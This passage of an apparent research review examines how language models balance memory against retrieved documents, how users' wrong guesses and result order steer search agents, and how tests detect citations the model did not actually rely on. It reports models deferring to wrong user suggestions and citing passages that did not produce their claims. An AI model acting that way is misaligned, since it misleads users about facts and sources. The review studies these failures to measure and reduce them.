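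A model whose first answer already matches the majority has no reason to change it, so those low rates don't show that the models resisted the evidence. A clearer test used only paragraphs that opposed the model's answer. The models then changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases, so they kept about a third of them despite seeing up to ten opposing paragraphs. Most models in Xie and colleagues' experiment showed much less resistance. But some resistance was reasonable here, because the questions were contested and an automated judge had rated three-quarters of the paragraphs as weak evidence.

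### Is it confirmation bias?

In psychology, confirmation bias means accepting evidence that fits a belief while resisting evidence against it. The term applies to a model only if the model gives a document more weight because it agrees with the model's memory. A memorization ratio above 50% can occur without this preference.

#### A justified prior

If a model's memory is as reliable as a typical document and independent of the documents in its context, an unbiased model would count memory as one more document and side with the majority. With one document on each side, memory breaks the tie, so the ratio should be near 100%, not 50%. GPT-4's ratio on PopQA was 65%. With one agreeing document and two contradicting ones, memory makes it a tie, and GPT-4's ratio was 50%. With only two contradicting documents, they outvote memory, and GPT-4's ratio was 9%. GPT-4 therefore relied on memory no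 more than this unbiased model would.

The assumption may make GPT-4 look better than it should, since only 51% of its unaided PopQA answers were right before the filtering. The experiment doesn't show how reliable documents usually are, so it can't settle whether GPT-4 should have changed its answer when two documents contradicted it and one agreed. Llama2-7B's behavior on StrategyQA is harder to defend. It kept its remembered answer 71% of the time when contradicting documents outnumbered agreeing ones by two to one, although only 57% of its unaided answers were right.

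Other results could also reflect a justified prior. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, which a model has probably seen most often in training. Su and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without evidence. The remembered answer was therefore always right, so a model that preferred the document agreeing with it was choosing the correct answer. Neither their study nor Xie and colleagues' can rule out a strong, well-founded prior as the explanation.

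#### Who wrote the documents

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, each model wrote its own agreeing passage, while ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passages for all of them. The agreeing passages might therefore have had an advantage in style as well as content. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) shows how large such an advantage can be. The study gave models two passages in random order, one written by a language model and one retrieved from Wikipedia, with closely matched average lengths. Only one of the two led to the correct answer. GPT-4 was right in 91% to 95% of cases when the generated passage led to the correct answer, but in only 18% to 19% when the Wikipedia passage did, although it could answer all of those questions from the Wikipedia passage alone.

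Models preferred generated passages to retrieved ones even when the generated passage contradicted what they remembered, so agreement with memory can't be the main cause. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* attributes the preference to how closely generated passages resemble the question and to their completeness, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into pieces that may begin or end mid-thought. Models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

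In Xie and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was the only model for which the same system wrote the documents on both sides. With one document on each side, its ratio was 43% on PopQA and 50% on StrategyQA, so it showed no preference for memory. This suggests that authorship contributed to the higher ratios of other models, although Vicuna-7B also fell below 50% on PopQA even though different systems wrote its two sides. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because Su and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write the evidence for both sides and still found a preference for the remembered answer.

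#### Order and repetition

Both studies randomized document order, so order can't explain an average preference for memory, but it can still decide individual answers. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer on 33% of PopQA questions when the agreeing passage came first and on 83% when the contradicting passage came first. PaLM2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and order barely affected GPT-4. In Su and colleagues' tests, placing the contradicting passage last lowered Llama2-70B's ratio to 39%, reversing the apparent bias.

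More recent studies mostly find an advantage for whatever comes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, measured how much each document raised the probability of a finished summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized documents about different people or things that shared a name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total. An even share would have been about a third, since each summary drew on about three documents. Naphade's study found a much smaller effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its first answer when the agreeing paragraph came before the opposing one.

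If a document that agrees with the model's memory is in the position the model favours, the result looks like confirmation bias in any single answer. This could happen often in practice because a search engine does not shuffle its results. If the ranking tends to put popular claims first, and the model has learned the same claims, position and memory will both lead the model towards the same answer.

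Repetition can't explain a preference when each side has one document, but it does distort larger collections. Naphade gave models either several different paragraphs against their answer or several paraphrases of one such paragraph:

| Model | Changed its answer after different paragraphs | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
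| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

A copy adds no independent evidence, so no prior could justify the models' departure from Bayes' rule here. The size of the effect is less certain, because a language model wrote the paraphrases while the different paragraphs came from the web, and the preference for generated text may account for part of the gap. With only one or two paragraphs, different ones worked better than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B. Repetition also had much less effect on that model once the context contained a paragraph supporting each side.

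Fouilhé and colleagues avoided the problem of style by repeating the same sentence word for word. In the Pythia models, the only ones they tested this way, a second copy was enough to make 85% to 97% of answers follow the context instead of the model's memory. Repetition favors whichever claim has more copies, so it produces selective support only when the repeated claim is also the one the model remembers.

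#### Updating without any memory

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, removed factual memory from the test by using invented words. A conversation might establish that things called Kitylu normally have a property called Atool and that a certain object is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that the object has the property. If a later message says that this object is an exception, the model should withdraw the conclusion. Formal rules determine the right answer at every turn, so a strong prior about the world can't justify keeping the old answer. The researchers generated 900 such conversations and tested nine models. They tested one of the models both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

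The prior in this experiment is the model's own answer on the previous turn. Sadhu and colleagues took the turns on which that answer was "yes" and measured the difference between two accuracies:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after contradicting updates

When reasoning about general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.935 and answered correctly after only 3.5% of the contradicting updates. The gap was 0.55 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.09 for Gemma-4-31B. The gap was usually smaller in conversations about categories and subcategories, where GPT-5.1's was 0.25. Some models identified contrary evidence but did not update their answers to match. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the contradicting updates as weakening the conclusion, yet gave the correct new answer after only 20% of them.

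This is the best evidence for something like confirmation bias, because it rules out a justified prior. A difference in authorship can't explain the gap either, since the program that generates the conversations supplies both the supporting and the contradicting updates. But "yes" remains correct after a supporting update and becomes wrong after a contradicting one, so a model that habitually says yes or repeats its last reply would show the same gap without weighing the evidence. The gap can also depend on the order of the questions. The researchers normally asked whether the conclusion held and then what effect the update had. When they reversed the questions, one Gemma model's gap rose from about zero to 0.26.

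Extended thinking reduced the gap on rules and exceptions from 0.670 to 0.008 in Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both with and without it. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that thinking helps the model work out how the rules and facts connect. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 0.67 on the same task.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps with retrieved documents. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the probability of an answer by less than one percentage point, but the prompt asked for the reasoning only after the model had answered. In Lai and Huang's study, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, resisted false passages best under the standard prompt. But it also had the largest rise in false answers, from 34% to 87%, when the prompt told it to treat the passage as its primary source.

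## How a first guess shapes what a search agent looks for and reads

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents and put them in the model's context. A search agent finds its own documents, and its first guess can affect how it words its queries, what the search returns, which results it opens and how it answers.

### A wrong guess planted before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tracked ten models through these steps. They generated fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents, each about 17 words long, so that a model could not know the answers from training. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In this type of world, three firsthand records from the time name the right author and three later records name a wrong one. The agent had eight actions. It could use each to search by keyword, which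 returned up to three titles with short extracts, or to open one document.

Each model answered 200 such questions under several conditions, always with the same documents. In the control condition, the user asked only the question. In the main test, the user also suggested the wrong author, said they believed this was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table compares these two conditions, and its last three columns give each rate first without the user's guess, then with it. "Opposing" documents are those that name the right author.

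| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned an opposing document | Agent opened an opposing document | Gave the wrong author after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
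| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Xiao and Yu left the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because it returned many empty answers, more often without the guess than with it.

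The two largest losses began with the wording of the query. Luna included the wrong author's name in 14% of its queries without the guess and in 79% with it. The search tool matches words, and each world has three documents that support the wrong author, so one query with that name can fill the page of results. With the guess, Luna's searches returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one 84% of the time, up from 40%. Sol behaved similarly. In the 66 trials where it still opened a document that opposed the guess, it never gave the wrong author, so its losses came almost entirely from searches that failed to return those documents.

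Luna and Sol may have preferred evidence for the guess, or they may only have copied the user's words into the query. Xiao and Yu say that their keyword search can't separate the two explanations. Opus 5 also used the guessed name more often, in 29% of its queries instead of 16%, but its accuracy did not fall.

Qwen3-Next mainly went wrong at the next step, choosing which documents to open. Its searches usually still returned an opposing document, but when they did, it opened one only 39% of the time, down from 77% without a guess from the user. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened opposing documents nearly as often as they had without the guess, but still gave the wrong author more often. In trials where MiniMax had opened an opposing document, it gave the wrong author 45% of the time with the user's guess and 23% without it, so part of its difficulty lies in judging between conflicting sources.

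### Why reading more opposing evidence did not always help

If a wrong guess keeps an agent away from opposing documents, telling it to look for them might help. Xiao and Yu tried this on six models by adding an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The user's wrong guess stayed in place.

| Model | Change in how often it opened an opposing document (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
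|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

The instruction worked as intended for Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, which had been missing the opposing documents. GLM-5 had already opened them in 74% of trials, so its gain must have come mostly from how it used them. MiniMax opened more of them and became less accurate. A second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points.

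The experiment doesn't explain MiniMax's decline. But opening documents on both sides only helps an agent that can tell which side is better. Here, that meant trusting firsthand records over later ones when there were three of each. The instruction to search against the leading hypothesis also applies when that hypothesis is correct, so an agent that had already found the right author would go looking for documents that name the wrong one.

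### Whose guess was it?

The guess came from the user, so these losses are not clear evidence that agents favour their own beliefs. A model that searched for the suggested name, or chose it after reading both accounts, may have been deferring to the user. Searching for the name is also a reasonable first step when a user asks the model to check a guess.

Deferring to users can also help. When the user suggested the right author, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points compared with no suggestion, and Luna gained the most. A wrong suggestion lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, so its gains and losses would cancel out if users were right about 59% of the time. An agent that follows users' guesses would therefore do well if its users are usually right, but badly if they come to it because they are confused.

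Xiao and Yu also had the agents state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was statistically clear. The result is weak evidence that an agent's own guess does little harm, because the facts are fictional. The agent has no memory of them, and any name it proposes is likely to be one that no document mentions. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a model remembers something and searches for it.

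Another of their experiments tested the effect of ownership more directly. They gave agents either a record of ten earlier search steps that led to a dead end or a neutral record of similar length and form. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead-end record than after the neutral one. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 for the other seven. Whether the prompt described the same notes as the agent's own work or a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. An agent can therefore continue an unproductive search even without treating it as its own.

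### When the first result supplies the guess

An agent that starts without a guess may get one from the top search result. In a separate set of worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results so that it always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only the order of the two documents that supported an answer. The agents had three actions, enough to search once and open two documents.

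Putting the wrong document first made agents more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax, and was statistically clear for all the models except Fable 5, which again had too many missing answers. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it refused to choose an answer in 89% of trials. Opus 5, which had resisted the user's wrong guess, was 26 points more likely to give the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. It gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. Sol opened the right document almost every time but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials.

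When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full, without searching, their order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. This comparison overstates the effect of searching itself, because the full set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, whereas an agent that opened two documents from the first page could see only one of each. Order may matter more during a search partly because the agent stops when the documents it has read are evenly split.

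An agent could break such a tie by searching further, but agents often don't. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet. Six leading models did little extra searching, and their accuracy collapsed even though they had unlimited access to truthful pages.

### Guesses from memory on real questions

Models can sometimes answer real questions from memory, which they can't do with questions about fictional worlds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines the role of memory using BrowseComp, a set of questions that usually require long web searches. Without tools, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then let the models search a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average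 fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

They also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result, and the share passed 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

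*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The query data fit this conclusion, although a model can also reason its way to a new search without having an answer in mind. The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% fits it less well, because agents that kept their remembered answers would have scored about as well as they did without tools. The agents instead gave up many correct answers when the search found no support. Memory seems to have guided what they searched for without determining their final answers.

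Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this reading in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six agents on the same 830 questions, using a collection in which people had labelled the documents that contain the answers. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved such a document and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. So the agents rarely answered from memory alone, though they may have used memory to choose which names to search for.

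An agent with less relevant knowledge would then have trouble knowing where to begin. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this with 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them without tools. With search, the eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp.

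A wrong guess can also distort how an agent reads the evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a question that asks for the state bird of Idaho but identifies the state only through clues about its capitol, population growth, governor and borders. GLM 5.1 read one clue as allowing a foreign answer, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, interpreted the remaining clues to fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another and got it right. Committing early is not a fault in itself, though. On another question, GLM 5.1 succeeded by settling on one candidate early, while Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches without finding the answer. GLM 5.1 was also the most accurate of the six agents overall and typically searched the least.

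In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how often search agents get stuck on a wrong candidate. They counted a search as showing confirmation bias if most of its queries focused on a single wrong answer, as judged by a language model that knew the right one. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, this happened in 6.7% to 9.7% of BrowseComp searches, depending on the software that ran the agent. In one example, the answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses. Overly general queries were much more common, at 34% to 59%. The definition misses an agent that makes few queries about its guess and then answers too soon, so it probably underestimates the influence of first guesses.

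### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Searching for a guess can be an unbiased way to test it, but it can also fail to show that the guess is too narrow. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1960, when Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and never learn that the rule is broader.

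In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to eleven model set-ups, with new rules and up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model stated its current guess and proposed a triple. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking proposed about one triple that broke its guess for every seven that fit, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about two that broke its guess for every three that fit, and found the rule in 73%.

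Set-ups that tried to disprove their guesses more often also tended to succeed more often, but success can improve in other ways. Extended thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model tried to disprove its guesses less often.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to reverse some property of the last triple, and the second was to find two complementary rules at once. Among the six set-ups that reason before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

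A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Similarly, a search for a guessed name can expose an error if the pages it returns contradict one of the clues. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, such a search could seldom expose the error, because the documents that named the wrong author supported that answer.

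### Starting from several guesses

One way to limit the influence of a first guess is to make several and compare the evidence for each. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first looked at where agents fail. In about 78% of failed BrowseComp searches, the earliest error the agent could not recover from was in choosing where to look. This share is much higher than Yen and colleagues' figure because it also includes vague searches that never settle on a candidate. On GAIA, a more general test of AI assistants, the share was only about 6%, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of question.

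Their system, HypoSearch, works in four steps:

1. It judges whether the question leaves several directions open. If not, it runs an ordinary search.
2. If so, it proposes up to five hypotheses.
3. It starts a separate search from each, with a limited budget. Each search may revise its hypothesis and reports the evidence for and against it.
4. It compares the reports, then either answers or proposes better hypotheses for another round.

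Keeping the searches separate prevents an early lead in one from shaping the queries in the others. On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%, but running five ordinary searches and taking the most confident answer reached 58.3%. The reported scores are all consistent with a 60-question test, which would make the difference between the two methods a single question. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching more than once. HypoSearch has a clearer advantage in tool calls. With Kimi K2.5, it made about 35% fewer than five full searches, though still more than three times as many as one search.

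In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) had a research agent follow a single line of search but made it easier for the agent to withdraw its conclusions. To measure the effect of the starting point, they ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started a GPT-4o agent from either the most or the least plausible. Later evidence overturned 24.0% of the conclusions the agent accepted when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. Starting from the least plausible belief also reduced the share of expected findings that reached the final report, from 17.5% to 12.9% on one benchmark.

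DeepRewind records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each conclusion. It blocks conclusions that would take a lot of work to reverse and that later searches are unlikely to test. If evidence against a conclusion appears after the agent has accepted it, DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and marks everything that depended on it as outdated. In runs with the worse start, DeepRewind reduced the share of overturned conclusions from 46.4% to 20.2%. It increased running time by about 14% across all runs.

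## Tests of whether the cited passage produced the claim

Readers can't tell where an answer came from just by looking at it and its citations, as the Berlin example showed. Researchers therefore change the passages, run the model again and compare the two replies. In the planted-phrase test, they copy words from the model's answer into another passage to see whether the model then cites that passage. In the substitution test, they replace a fact throughout the passages with a false one to see which version the model reports.

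Both tests fit the definition of a faithful citation that Wallat and colleagues proposed. Adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same, but altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it. Wallat and colleagues tested only the first condition. When the cited document changes, a model can keep its answer by using another document or its memory, and they thought current techniques were too weak to detect this. Abbas and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by editing every passage at once, so that no other document contained the original fact.

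### Planting the model's own words

Wallat and colleagues ran the planted-phrase test on Command R+, using real questions that people had asked and that Wikipedia can answer. Command R+ marks which words each citation covers. These cited statements were short, typically about four tokens, and the model cited three documents on average for each one. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five passages, with citations.
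2. The researchers took a cited statement from the answer and added its words to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered document in its context.
4. If the new answer repeated the statement, the researchers recorded whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered Carl Weathers and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon passage as well as documents 1 and 2.

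The results depended heavily on which document the words were added to. Random documents came from searches for other questions. Relevant but uncited documents were ones Command R+ had classified as relevant but then not used.

| Altered document | Tests | New answer repeated the statement | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
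| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

When Wallat and colleagues first reported these results in 2024, they concluded that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. In 57% of the cases they counted, the model cited a relevant document after the researchers had planted the right words in it. This figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary documents contain no planted words. In the *Rocky* example, the citation to the Nixon passage is plainly wrong, but the two original citations remained and may have been faithful.

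The test also assumes that the altered document doesn't support the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document in each case where it had cited one. It produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given the documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore did not contain enough to produce the claim. But the rate for the original documents is also low, and the researchers had expected a wider gap. They suggest that the model's wording varies from one run to the next, or that some of the original citations were unfaithful.

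That instability also affects the percentages in the table. In 30% to 37% of tests, the new answer did not repeat the statement, and the researchers discarded these tests because they could not compare citations for statements that had changed. Counting the discarded tests as cases in which the model did not cite the altered document lowers the three rates to 9%, 39% and 35%. These are minimums, since the model may have cited the altered document in some of those tests for a reworded version of the statement.

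### What the model cites when nothing is planted

A raw rate doesn't show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control that measures this. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not keep its old citation and add another, as Command R+ did with the Nixon passage. From each cited sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters.

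In an example from Khan and Bhuyan, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from an article about Ledger. Another of the five passages in its context summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the Ledger passage was still in the context.

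To find how much of the effect comes from the planted words, they subtract the rate in the control:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

Their main version plants the words in a passage that the search returned but the answer did not cite. They could work out in advance that the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, they ran the model so that the same prompt always gives the same answer, and the original answer did not cite this passage for the sentence in question. The raw rate is therefore also the attributable rate.

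The table gives the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions, with 95% intervals. For the last column, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question, then planted the words in it.

| Questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | 95% interval | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
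| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for questions based on Wikipedia at roughly one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and draws longer answers, it is about one in 34. They could not tell whether the type of text or the length of the answers made the difference. A rate from one set of questions therefore does not describe the model in general. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by reinforcement learning had broadly similar rates.

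Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control for the unrelated passages, because inserting a new passage might change the citations even without planted words. It almost never did, since the control answers cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases across the four models they tested.

#### How selection produced a rate of 79% to 90%

The control mattered most for passages that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the new answer, they found that it cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without a control, this would look like widespread post-rationalization.

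With nothing planted, however, the figure was 100%, because the researchers included a passage in this group only if the original answer had cited it somewhere, and the control reproduces the original answer. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 control cases and in 58 of the 69 cases with planted words, so planting reduced citations by 16 percentage points. The high raw rate came from how the researchers selected the passages.

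A stricter count, limited to the sentence whose words the researchers had copied, did find an effect. That sentence cited the altered passage in 11% to 20% of cases with the planted words and almost never without them. Only RAGTruth had enough questions of this kind for a reliable estimate, which was 10.6%.

Wallat and colleagues' 55% may not be the same kind of artefact, because they counted only citations attached to the copied statement, not citations anywhere in the answer. But they did not measure how often Command R+ would have added the document on a second run without planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also object to discarding answers that do not repeat the copied words. In their own runs, those words came back in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted, because the model had written them before, so their reappearance is not evidence that planting had an effect.

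Researchers also cannot assume a control rate of zero for every model. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved complete searches by GPT-5.4 and had the model write its final answer again from the same material. Between identical runs, whether the answer cited a particular source changed 15% of the time. In a planted-phrase test, such a model would sometimes cite the altered passage by chance, and only repeated runs without the planted words could show how often.

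#### A more innocent reading

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the moved citations. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary contained words from the answer once they were planted there. A model that cites it may be following the instruction too literally. In the Ledger example, the planted fragment also follows a sentence about the Joker, so a careless reader might join the two and conclude that the passage names the actor. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a general tendency to notice the ends of passages could contribute to the effect.

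A moved citation can also be less misleading on Natural Questions than in the Ledger example. For 186 of the 499 questions, all five passages came from a single document, so a moved citation still leads the reader to the right document, although not to the part that supports the claim.

### Replacing the fact

The substitution test changes the evidence itself. Abbas and colleagues ran it on six models, with 800 questions from a set called ASQA and five retrieved passages for each question:

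1. The model answers the question from the passages, with citations.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The program replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, the test attributes the claim to the passages. If it gives the original number, the test attributes the claim to the model's memory.

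For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the passages were edited to date the film to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the date as 1977 and cited three of the passages, so the test labelled this claim as coming from memory.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
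| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Among the Qwen models, the rate rises with size, though most of the evidence is that the two smallest models had low rates and the largest had a high one. The 3B and 7B models had indistinguishable rates. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B had about twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B.

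Larger models may have higher rates partly because they remember more. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number for 13.2% of the facts it could state without documents, but for 2.9% of those it could not. Even so, it followed the edited passages on 191 of the 220 facts it knew.

The test covers only claims that contain a number to edit. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained one, compared with 16.5% on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, and 21.8% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B on ELI5 and QAMPARI were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they are based on four and three claims from memory. The test also gave no result in 19% to 24% of cases because the second answer contained neither number. Claims about causes, opinions or the wording of a law could behave quite differently from dates.

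#### How false the new number is

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes to the dates:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The model's memory and the original passages are the same in every row, so the share of claims that first came from memory can't have changed. The rows differ in how easily the model could tell that the passages were wrong. GPT-4o behaved similarly with the altered drug doses in *ClashEval*. This behavior is sensible under Bayes' rule, because an honest source is much more likely to be wrong by three years than by 150.

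Abbas and colleagues therefore say the quantity reflects resistance to contradicting evidence more than the origin of claims in general. They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring origin, because rejecting a date that is off by only a few years takes more than a sense of what is plausible. For that change, the rates are 4.6% and 8.5%, well below the headline figures.

The Seljuk example from the start of this report is unusually easy to reject. The program treats only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplies all others by a factor, so it changed 1037 to 1866. Excluding dates changed this way, along with two other errors in handling numbers, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

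The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory also rose with the number of worked examples of cited answers in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two (the default) and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model that cites more readily has more citable claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of claims from memory, but not a larger share. The number of passages made no clear difference, with rates of 9.1% for one passage and 7.7% for ten.

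#### The error in the titles

In the first version of their test, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Across the conditions they checked, the original number still appeared in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the claims that the test had attributed to memory.

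They found the error when people checked the labels without seeing them. The checkers disagreed with the automatic label in 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. After correcting it, the researchers ran the affected conditions again:

| Model and questions | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
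| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

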